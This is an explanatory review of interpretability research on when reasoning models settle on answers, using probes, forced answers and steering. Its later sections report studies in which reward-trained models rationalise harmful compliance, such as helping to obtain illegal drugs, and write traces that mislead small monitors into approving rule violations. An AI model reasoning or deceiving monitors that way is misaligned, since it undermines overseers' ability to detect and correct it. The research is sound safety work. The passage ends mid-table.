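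Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took activations at the final colon. They randomised whether option A or B meant yes and had the probe predict yes or no, so a preference for one letter could not raise its score. On anachronisms and social actions, the difference-of-means probes had an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model. AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on the ordering puzzles.

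Written reasoning also helped most on the puzzles. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%, while on anachronisms the same model gained less than half a percentage point. One would expect this pattern if the probes detect answers that the model has already computed, but telltale wording would produce a similar one. The word "iPhone" in a sentence about Iwo Jima is a stronger clue to the answer than a description of three birds on a branch.

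A behavioural check avoids that ambiguity. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed, so the models seldom needed the reasoning they had written. When the researchers instead inserted a subtly mistaken argument, 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronisms task changed, so the early answers could still be revised. Whether they count as considered choices depends on whether the models would ever have written such arguments themselves.

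Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction and, for comparison, along random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers in every case, and the difference was clearest in the larger models. Strong steering along random vectors changed up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the model could only guess between two options.

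Some of the steered traces included a false claim that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others included the correct facts but reached a conclusion that contradicted them. One repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that in cases like this one, the answer must have changed by a route that bypassed the written reasoning.

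They acknowledge a simpler explanation. They added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens, so it may have directly changed which answer word the model chose. Steering also seems to have damaged the reasoning more generally. A judge model classified 200 of the changed responses and found both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow in 108 of them, more than in the two more orderly patterns combined.

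The same method gave weaker results on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained by reward to reason before answering. Its early probes scored well below those of the other models on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any answers. Esakkiraja and colleagues, however, could predict the same model's tool calls before it reasoned. So a finding that a model decides early may hold only for the kind of task tested. Cox and colleagues suggest that reward training may lead the model to compute its answer in the trace instead of beforehand. Their comparison can't show that reward training is the cause, because gpt-oss-20b differs from the Gemma and Qwen models in many other ways.

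### A choice that becomes readable late

Mendi and Bent used stricter controls on their group-conversation task and found little sign of an early choice when Qwen3-8B reasoned before deciding whether to speak.

The moments that called for speech came from purpose-written scenarios, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the source of the text. To control for this, the researchers tested the probe within one type of scenario at a time. They also chose layers using only the training data and ran a text-only baseline.

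Before reasoning began, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 and the text-only baseline's was 0.631, a gap smaller than the variation in either figure. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the trace, then reached 0.976 at the end.

This suggests that the choice formed late in the reasoning. The timing of the change is imprecise because the study had only 196 examples for this test and no readings between the three-quarter point and the end. The final figure may also reflect a decision that the trace has already stated outright. Mendi and Bent found almost no early signal beyond the text baseline in the short scenarios, but they found a modest early signal in complete conversations.

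The early activations did contain other information. Before reasoning, a five-option probe could identify what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a factual correction or a definition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51 (chance was 0.20). By the end of the trace, accuracy had fallen to 0.34. The model seems to have represented what kind of help was needed before it settled on a response, so this is again information about the input rather than a choice.

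By contrast, for the version fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, the probe's AUROC at the end of the prompt was 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. Probes can therefore detect a decision at that point in this task if the model has already made one.

The high early scores for tool calls might also shrink under these controls, but the studies differ in other ways too. A model can often tell from a tool's description whether to call it, while judging when to interrupt people may take more thought.

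### The word the model is about to write

A model weighing several candidates writes their names as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, which Han and colleagues call an imminent-emission signal. If the name is also the eventual answer, a probe can predict the answer correctly even though the model has not yet settled on it.

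To separate the two, they trained two probes on activations from the same token. One predicted M, the candidate the model would name next, and the other predicted F, its final answer. They used a synthetic puzzle, DecisionDepth, in which every candidate appears once and in the same role, so the wording doesn't reveal the answer. The main analysis used runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but still answered correctly. They took the token just before it first named a wrong candidate, so M and F always differed.

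The probes scored each candidate k by

s_k = (Ux)·(Va_k)

Here x is the model's activation, a_k is a vector representing the candidate, and the trained matrices U and V reduce each to four numbers. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score.

The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at F is right 1/K of the time. M is never the correct answer, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the correct answer would be right 1/(K − 1) of the time. The researchers subtract the appropriate level from each accuracy to get the emission gap:

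Δ_emit = [Acc(M) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [Acc(F) − E(1/K)]

E denotes the average over puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 0.966 for the next name and 0.221 for the final answer, with chance levels of 0.234 and 0.186. The gap is

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.575. In both models, the activations revealed which wrong candidate was coming next and almost nothing about the answer.

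The researchers also tracked the answer probe's accuracy as Qwen3.5-4B approached its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. A reading taken only at the token before the answer would have looked like a firm decision.

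A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe is insensitive. To check, the researchers added the correct candidate's vector to the activations and retrained the probe. Its accuracy was 97.5% with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at 3%, compared with 22.1% with nothing added. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this form, but the model might represent its answer in another form that the probe would miss.

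#### The opposite result in Qwen3-8B

Han and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions. They used a larger probe that drew on every token so far, and tested it wherever the next option letter in the trace differed from the model's final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe's accuracy at one layer exceeded its baseline by 0.23 for the next letter and by 0.63 for the final answer. The gap between the two was almost the same at a deeper layer.

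Further checks suggest that this probe was tracking the model's own answer. It scored 0.40 above baseline even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, so it wasn't just repeating recent text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. For an agent, the same test would distinguish a leaning towards a tool call from knowledge of whether the tool fits.

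The comparison somewhat favours the final answer, because the answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. The two targets ranked in the same order after an adjustment for how much each could improve on its baseline. Qwen3-8B was also the third model the researchers tried for this follow-up, after two others failed validity checks.

The model, task, token positions and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear what reversed the result. The researchers tried to find out by testing two models on both tasks. On the puzzles, the probes for the next name did not train reliably, so there was no usable comparison. The researchers rightly don't treat this failure as evidence that the information was missing. In an exploratory run on the exam questions, Qwen3.5-4B also showed a stronger signal for the final answer at one layer, so the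 choice of model may not fully explain the reversal.

#### Causal tests that failed or proved little

The researchers next tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate on the puzzles. To check that their method could change an answer at all, they first applied it at the point where the model writes its answer. None of 400 answers changed. The method did have some effect when they applied it before wrong candidates, changing the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But because it failed the first check, they draw no conclusion about whether the signal they had read affects the answer.

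They then replaced the whole activation vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The model wrote the other name in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

The change of name is unsurprising, because the full vector just before a name must contain the information the model needs to write it. The stability of the final answer is more interesting, because it suggests that the next candidate a model mentions may have little effect on its conclusion. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, since they had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as no effect.

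#### Which readings are at risk

Imminent emission is a less serious problem for the readings Esakkiraja and colleagues take before the trace begins, because the next token starts the reasoning and the tool call is typically hundreds of tokens away. It is more serious when the action comes next, as it does for their near-perfect scores at the end of the trace and for Mendi and Bent's scores of 0.976 after reasoning and 0.997 for a model that answers at once.

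### Controls for an early reading

Suppose a probe can predict the song agent's tool calls before the agent reasons. A text-only baseline, trained and tested on the same requests as the probe, would show how much of the probe's score the wording explains. Word counts are a fairly weak baseline when the choice depends on matching a request to a tool. A small, separate language model that reads the prompt and predicts the action would be a stronger one.

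The auditor should also retrain the probe with the labels shuffled at random. Its score should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the assumed chance level is wrong. Mendi and Bent's five-way probe still scored about 0.29 with shuffled labels, so 0.29 is a fairer baseline for it than 0.20. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, a probe with shuffled labels scored 0.43 where they expected 0.33, because the model tended to discuss the options in order. They withheld their conclusion from that experiment.

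If the probe finds nothing, the auditor can plant a weak signal in the activations of runs that ended in a tool call and check whether the probe recovers it. If the probe does find something, the auditor needs to test for other things it could be detecting at the same token. For the song agent, these would include the next word and whether any available tool suits the request. A leaning towards calling the tool should still be detectable when no tool suits the request.

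A causal test should change only the early state. The auditor would add the tool-call vector at the last token of the prompt, leave all later tokens alone, and compare the effect with that of random and unrelated vectors of the same size. None of the steering experiments above was restricted in this way. The auditor would also have to confirm that the method can change an action in a case where it should, because otherwise a null result could simply mean that the method doesn't work.

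Even if a reading passed all of these tests, the cause of the early preference would still be unknown, and none of the four studies shows that reward training caused one. Mendi and Bent came closest to testing this. They ran the same probes on their original model and on two versions they had trained by reward. Before reasoning, the probes scored at or near the level for shuffled labels in every layer of all three models, so the training had not produced a detectable early choice. But the training had also barely changed how well the model made its decisions, so there was little for the probes to detect.

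Comparing an agent with the reference model also requires a measure other than AUROC, which reflects only rankings. AUROC could be 0.95 in both versions of the agent even if reward training had doubled the rate of tool calls. To detect a stronger leaning toward tool calls, the auditor would run both versions on the same prompts and compare the probabilities that well-calibrated probes give to a tool call before any reasoning.

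## When the choice settles during reasoning

A probe at the end of the prompt gives one reading per run. To find out when the song agent settled on its tool call, an auditor needs readings throughout the trace. The most direct way to get them is to interrupt the agent repeatedly and make it choose immediately.

### The forced-answer procedure

1. Let the agent finish as usual, and save its trace and final output.
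2. Choose points at which to cut the trace, such as the end of each sentence or every 20 tokens. Include a cut before the first token.
3. At each cut k, give the model the original prompt, the trace up to k and a fixed suffix that demands an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Record the probability the model gives to each allowed answer, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The most probable answer, â_k, is the preferred answer at that cut.
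5. Find the commitment point, the earliest cut from which the preferred answer never changes again:

k* = min{k : â_j = â_k for every j ≥ k}

Suppose the song agent writes a 140-token trace and then sets the volume to 100. An auditor cuts the trace every 20 tokens and forces a choice between calling the tool and apologising, with these invented results:

| Tokens of trace read | Probability of tool call | Preferred answer |
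|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | call |
| 20 | 0.71 | call |
| 40 | 0.38 | apology |
| 60 | 0.27 | apology |
| 80 | 0.53 | call |
| 100 | 0.82 | call |
| 120 | 0.93 | call |
| 140 | 0.98 | call |

The preference reverses at 40 tokens and again at 80, so the commitment point is 80 tokens, or 57% of the way through the trace. The early preference for the call matches the final output but doesn't count as commitment, because the agent moved away from it.

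Researchers define commitment in different ways, which affects the result. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also requires a margin: the log-odds of the preferred answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), must be at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. The song agent would then commit at 120 tokens. Commitment can also be defined as the cut with the largest single rise in the probability of the final answer, which here is 0.29 at 100 tokens.

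All of these definitions require the complete trace. An auditor watching the agent live would see a probability of 0.71 at 20 tokens but could not know that two reversals would follow.

If the model continues from each cut and always picks the most probable token, it will write the same trace again, and every cut will appear to lead to the final output. Zhang and colleagues point out that this agreement is not evidence of early commitment. Forcing an answer at each cut avoids the problem because it records the probabilities of the alternatives there.

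### Beliefs, values and moves in a maze

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b as an agent in a nine-by-nine maze, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the agent saw the whole maze and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It then reasoned and chose to move left, right, up or down. A planning program could work out the best moves exactly.

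The researchers first asked whether the agent's moves fitted its own information and preferences. They estimated its belief, a probability for each possible state s of the maze, with probes on its activations. They estimated its preferences by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would explain them. If action a leads from state s to a new state with value Q(s, a), the fitted model assumes

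P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

The expected regret of the agent's actual move, a*, is the value it loses on average compared with the best move in each state:

Δ = E[max_a Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a*)]

Here E is the average over the agent's estimated belief. Adding and subtracting the value of the best single move under that belief, max_a E[Q(s, a)], splits the regret into two parts:

R = max_a E[Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a*)]

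I = E[max_a Q(s, a)] − max_a E[Q(s, a)]

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not making the best move given what it believes. I is the value of perfect state information, the extra value it could get by knowing its exact state before moving. In a constructed example, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would give 3.95, and choosing with the state known would give 5.34 on average. So R is 1.48, I is 1.39 and the total regret is 2.87.

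A habit that overrides the agent's own information would tend to increase R. For example, R would be large if the song agent represented the fact that set_volume can't play music, valued an honest reply more than a pointless call, and still made the call.

Over 3,194 decisions, R fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. I rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. After reasoning, the agent's moves fit its estimated beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. On maze states not used in training, the probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

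The agent may still have known where it was despite the loss of precision. Arghal and colleagues found that in similar mazes, activations shift during reasoning from a broad picture of the surroundings towards the next move. The later probes read the last three tokens before the action, where information about location may be less prominent.

The fall in R also depends on a fairly weak model of the agent's preferences. The agent had four possible moves, and in states held out from fitting, the fitted values predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so the two figures for R aren't strictly on the same scale. They also forced the "before" move by making the agent act straight from the prompt.

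In a separate four-room maze, values fitted to the best moves predicted those moves 96.0% of the time, while values fitted to the agent's own moves predicted the agent's moves 45.4% of the time. This suggests that the activations contain clearer information about the best move than the agent's behaviour shows. The gap may also arise because a planner's choices are more regular and so easier to predict.

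### Six changes of preference, then commitment

Okcu and colleagues then applied the forced-answer procedure to 1,276 decisions, cutting each reasoning trace at up to 80 points. The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 over the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 over the final quarter. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the trace, with a median of 524 tokens remaining. The preferred move changed an average of six times before the commitment point.

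These changes became rarer as the reasoning went on. The chance that the preferred move would change by the next cut fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

A forced answer might just repeat a move that the model has recently mentioned in its trace, much as a probe can pick up what the model is about to output. To check this, the researchers looked separately at 35,379 cuts made before the model had named any candidate move. The average probability of the eventual move still rose from 0.35 to 0.92, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. But the model had committed before naming any move in only 37% of decisions. The late cuts also come from unusual traces that go a long way without naming a move, so the result may not hold for a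 typical decision.

The model's preference usually settled well before the model stated it in the trace. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that concluded in favour of the final move, after which the model mentioned no other move. In all but one of these decisions, the forced answer had stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

When the agent's preferred move changed, it was rarely correcting a mistake about its immediate surroundings. For 46 decisions, the researchers asked the model throughout the trace about six facts: whether there was a wall on each side, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. The model sometimes switched from a best move to a worse one with all six answers right. However, these questions would not detect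 a mistake about a longer route.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

To see what controls the choice, Okcu and colleagues first gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning trace from another that had ended in a different move. The forced answer mostly followed the trace. The move from the trace's original decision had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the researchers cut the trace, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the prompt's original decision.

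Adding one sentence could change the model's answer. The researchers inserted a claim that the second most probable move was correct, worded as if the model had just rechecked the grid. The forced answer switched to that move every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the claim mattered.

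In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), ending otherwise unchanged reasoning with a line that stated the correct answer raised accuracy on 60 problems from 16.7% to 56.7%. When the added line stated a wrong answer, the model followed it 61.7% of the time. These figures probably overstate how much a stray thought would affect a normal run, because the model had to answer immediately after reading the added line. If the model can continue reasoning, it may recover. In *Thought Branches* (2025), models often ignored inserted sentences or quickly overrode them.

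Changing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues worked on the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of the same size. Replacing the activations across all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

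The targeted vector's failure is inconclusive, because the researchers had no vector known to work in this model and tested only some layers and kinds of edit. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports larger effects from removing a direction associated with the answer from a model's activations. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one reasoning benchmark. The two results are compatible, because it is easier to disrupt an answer than to turn it into a chosen alternative.

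### Exam questions and mathematics

Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with the results of a probe and a monitor. The probe combined activations from all the tokens so far. The monitor was a separate language model that judged whether the partial trace had indicated an answer. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of science questions.

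They were looking for what they call performative reasoning, where a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 0.9 from the start, but the model still went through all four options three times. On a question about Python code, the probe first gave the highest probability to an answer that would have been right for Python 2, then switched when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

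To measure this across questions, the researchers compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the trace. The difference between the two rates is large when the forced answer is accurate from the start and the monitor only gradually catches up. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was less clear for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185. The monitor could give no answer when the trace hadn't indicated one, so some of the gap on easy questions comes from the monitor withholding an answer.

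Across DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained to imitate it, a probe could generally read the answer to an MMLU-Redux question earlier in the reasoning when the model was larger. The researchers suggest that larger models can recall more of the answers and so need less reasoning.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence and located the largest single rise in the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A single sentence often accounted for most of the model's shift from uncertainty to its final answer.

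The position of this jump, called the commitment boundary, depended mainly on the model. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma, depending on the dataset, and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b.

The researchers also trained probes to recognise the boundary, so that a system could stop reasoning there. When reasoning stopped after five consecutive sentences registered as final, gpt-oss-20b kept 98% of its full accuracy on MATH-500 while skipping 26% of the tokens. Stopping at the first such sentence skipped 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy.

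The two studies differ on whether phrases such as "wait" and "but" show real doubt. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout. Scalena and colleagues found such words about as often after the commitment boundary as before it. Both can be true, since the first study compares different responses and the second compares parts of the same response. A doubtful phrase may suggest that a question was hard for the model without showing that its answer is still unsettled at that point.

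### Gradual or abrupt?

In the maze, the average preference strengthened gradually and changed six times. On the mathematics problems, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-20b showed the gradual pattern in one study and the abrupt pattern in the other.

Averaging explains part of it. If 100 runs each jump from a probability of 0.25 to 1 at different points in the trace, their average rises smoothly even though no single run does. The maze agent's rise from 0.35 to 0.92 is an average of this kind, and so are the gradual curves for GPQA-Diamond. But averaging can't produce six reversals in a single decision, so the maze agent did waver rather than jump once.

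The two studies also count changes differently. Okcu and colleagues count every change in the most probable move, however narrow its lead. Scalena and colleagues usually count an intermediate answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold halfway between its confidence without reasoning and its confidence with the full trace. With this threshold, about 41% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 contained an intermediate answer that differed from the final one, compared with about 89% without it. The mathematics traces therefore also contain many temporary answers, but the model's confidence in most of them is low.

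Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These exclusions make sense for studying useful reasoning, but they favour traces with a large jump in confidence. They also remove the cases where an early preference survives to the end, which an auditor looking for a trained tendency would most want to see.

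The tasks probably also contribute. The model can't put much probability on the answer to a long calculation until it has done the calculation. In the maze, it chooses among four moves, and a sentence about one wall may slightly favour one of them. An agent deciding whether to make a tool call seems closer to the maze, while one computing an argument for the call may be closer to the mathematics problems. None of these experiments tested that.

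### Is the text after commitment idle?

Even if an agent commits halfway through its trace, the second half can still affect its answer. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on a set of competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the commitment boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, it kept its answer in only 61%. With half the numbers altered, it kept its answer in 72% of runs when the changes came after the boundary and 27% when they came before.

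This is good evidence that the earlier text matters more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the later text, the model could still read the intact earlier text, whereas an altered earlier text had nothing after it that might correct the error. Altering half the later numbers also changes the answer in 28% of runs, so the model does sometimes follow the later text.

The definition of commitment also makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. By definition, the preferred answer doesn't change after the commitment point, so the text the model wrote after that point can't have changed it. But a considered choice requires only that the reasoning could have changed the output. Suppose the song agent commits to an apology and then checks the tool's description once more. The apology stands because the description doesn't mention playback, but if it had, the check might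 have reversed the choice. An auditor would have to resample the later text to find out how often it would reverse a choice.

The later text in the maze doesn't look like padding either. A language model sorted the sentences in 1,004 of the decisions by function. The share describing the maze fell from 68% before commitment to 29% after, while the share working on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. The agent had apparently settled on a move before doing much of the work that would justify it. It may have been rationalising the move or checking a good first guess.

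Errors provide a different test, because useful later reasoning should correct some of them. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reasons about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option already led by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead until the end. In the other two-thirds, the wrong option took its final lead only in the second half. Both figures exclude early errors that later reasoning corrected. The researchers also took only five readings per trace, so they could have missed brief reversals.

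An agent may commit to part of an action while the rest remains open. The song agent might decide early to call set_volume and use the remaining text to choose between 60 and 100. A forced choice between calling set_volume and apologising would show no change during that time, although the user would notice the difference in volume. Scalena and colleagues add that later text could affect the model's confidence or its behaviour in later turns, neither of which a forced answer measures.

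### Does a forced answer show an existing preference?

Cutting off a model's reasoning trace to see which answer it favors can itself create that preference, because the unfinished text and the sudden demand for an answer may both affect the response.

The clearest case comes from simple addition. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested several versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 100 sums. The final version, which had gone through reward training, got 98% right when it answered without reasoning. When Dalton gave it two-thirds of its own reasoning trace and made it answer, it got 17% right, compared with 95% when it had the full trace.

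The model could almost certainly still add. A trace cut off in the middle of a calculation may end with a partial sum or the result for a single column, and the model may then continue with one of these numbers instead of the answer. In a related test on longer sums, accuracy started fairly high, dropped after the first few steps of the trace and recovered near the end. The commitment point would therefore come late, even for an answer the model could have given immediately.

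The opposite distortion can make a preference look early, as may have happened when Mendi and Bent turned off their model's reasoning. A forced choice always produces an answer, even when the model has no particular preference. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, when the agent eventually chose to move right, that move already had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. When it eventually chose to move up or down, the chosen move had an average probability of 0.14 before reasoning. The agent may have had a real early preference for moving right, but the fixed maze layout or the wording of the demand could also have favoured that answer. The researchers used a single suffix, so their data can't separate these explanations.

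Small choices of format can affect the result. Zhang and colleagues computed the probability of complete answer phrases, which they note depends on the phrases' wording and length. Cox and colleagues removed reasoning in two ways. In the first, they also left reasoning out of the prompt's worked examples. In the second, they kept the reasoning in the examples and replaced only the model's own with an ellipsis. They suspect the second version is easier because the examples still show the model how to approach the task. An auditor should therefore repeat the procedure with several suffixes and answer orders, and be wary of any early preference that changes with them.

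It also helps to compare forced answers with a probe, which reads the model's activations without interrupting it. In Boppana and colleagues' largest models, both methods found the final answer early when the questions were easy, so the interruption is unlikely to have created those preferences. In the smaller models, the probe became more accurate during the trace while the forced answer barely improved, so an auditor who relied only on forced answers would have dated the choice too late. The researchers suggest that the sudden demand for an answer may be too unlike the text these models normally produce.

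This comparison works only if the probe is independent of the cuts. Scalena and colleagues trained their probes on labels from forced answers, so the probes' success doesn't show that the preferences existed without the interruption. In the maze, the final forced answer matched the agent's actual move in all 1,276 decisions, but this is also weak support because the trace was nearly complete by the last cut, leaving little reasoning to disrupt.

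None of the three main studies applied the procedure to a reference model, so the origin of the preferences whose timing they measured is unknown. Dalton, however, gave each partial trace to versions of the model from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reward training. He found the U shape in all three, so reward training is not needed to produce the drop in the middle.

The same design would suit the song agent. An auditor could give the agent's partial traces to both the agent and its reference model, and force both to answer at the same cuts. If both prefer the tool call only after reading a certain sentence, that sentence is probably enough to produce the preference. If only the audited agent prefers the call, the training has changed how the model responds to the same prompt and text. Some of the distortion from cutting the trace should cancel out because both models are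 interrupted at the same points, unless the training also changed how the model reacts to interruption.

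## What reasoning does to a trained tendency

In most of the timing experiments above, nobody knew where the model's preference had come from. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by supplying the preference themselves and observing how the model handles it in its reasoning. They have done so with rewards, hints in the prompt, and fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking.

An agent can use reasoning to test a preference against the facts or to justify it. In motivated reasoning, the agent argues for a conclusion it favours because of something the argument leaves out. Suppose the song agent calls set_volume out of a habit from reward training, but writes in its trace that anyone who asks for a song must want the sound turned up. This argument is weak, and it omits the habit that produced the call.

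In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, where the trace misreports the process that produced the answer. A trace can be faithful and still motivated if the process it records was slanted from the start. An auditor who shows that a trace is faithful therefore still has to check whether its arguments are good.

### Rewarding a choice, then instructing against it

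Howe and Carroll used rewards to train five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each towards one behaviour. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests. The other four answered questions that offered two options, and learned to recommend the risky option, the safe option, the immediate payoff or the larger delayed payoff. Each copy always wrote a reasoning trace before its answer. It made 16 attempts at each training prompt, and the algorithm trained it towards the highest-scoring attempt and away from the lowest-scoring one. After ten rounds, rewards were usually at their maximum.

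The researchers then gave each copy about 60 new prompts, along with a "constitution", a list of principles describing the opposite of the behaviour they had rewarded. The copy trained to prefer immediate payoffs, for example, was given principles favouring long-term benefit. The researchers repeated the test as training went on, and compliance fell in all five settings. The copies trained towards risk and towards safety both ended up acting against their constitutions, so a leaning already present in the original model can't explain both results.

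The traces changed along with the answers. When a user asked how to get illegal drugs without being caught, the model after one round of training reasoned that the request was harmful and planned to explain the dangers and legal consequences instead. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request did not directly violate the principle of harmlessness because it did not explicitly promote hate or harm towards anyone, and it planned an overview of dealers and online marketplaces. In another trace, the model justified writing a racist essay by reasoning that the essay would make people angry, which would raise awareness and help to combat racism.

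In the four settings with two options, the prompt encouraged this kind of argument. The model had to say what it wanted to do before considering the principles and, if the two seemed to conflict, "explain how your choice actually fulfills them". The wording stayed the same throughout training, so it can't account for the fall in compliance, but it probably accounts for some of the rationalising. Howe and Carroll also tried stricter prompts, with instructions to apply the principles directly. The models complied more often on average, but in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still usually increased. The objection also applies less to the result on harmful requests, because that constitution included instructions to consider the user's intent and the possible risks.

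The training data was extreme, since every reward in a run favoured behaviour that the later constitution opposed. Howe and Carroll doubt that a leading laboratory would train on such data, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the data were bad. They used one small model and ran each experiment once.

In the follow-up *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the principles were part of the models' training instead of the prompt. The paper reports that when reward training taught these models to answer harmful requests, they argued that their rules did not cover those requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had not been trained on the principles, often gave no justification. An auditor could look for such arguments as a sign that a model is learning to break its rules. But when the rewards favoured reward hacking instead, training on the principles may have made rule-breaking harder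 to monitor.

### How monitors judged the traces

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each trace from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the two researchers also rated 50 traces by hand. The two sets of ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. After reducing the scale to two categories, the researchers computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

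κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The result was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. The hand ratings all came from one setting at one stage of training, so the judge's accuracy elsewhere is less certain.

A separate experiment tested whether the traces could mislead a monitor that had to decide if the model had followed its constitution. The monitor, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, judged each response twice, once from the final answer alone and once with the trace as well. In some cases it caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the trace. These cases became more common over training in every setting. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, at most two of 60 responses misled it this way, regardless of how much training the model had received.

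The small monitor made more errors as training went on, but Howe and Carroll counted the errors without dividing by the number of violations, which also rose. The count could therefore have risen even if the traces misled the monitor at a constant rate. The individual cases still show that access to a trace can make a monitor worse.

Developers often use small monitors because large ones are expensive. They could have the small monitor pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but Howe and Carroll point out that it won't pass on a case if the trace has led it to accept the response with confidence. Their design suggests that developers could address this cheaply by running the small monitor with and without the trace and passing on any response where the two verdicts differ. That would work only where the answer reveals the violation. For instance, an auditor couldn't tell from a rejected loan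 application alone that the model had rejected it because of the applicant's nationality.

### When a hint supplies the preference

Howe and Carroll end by suggesting probes on activations as an alternative to monitors that read text. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) compared the two, using a preference that came from the prompt. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer written into the conversation as if the model had already given it, or a tag in the question's metadata.

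They labelled each response by comparing the model's answers to the two versions of the question. If the hint points to B, the labels are:

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
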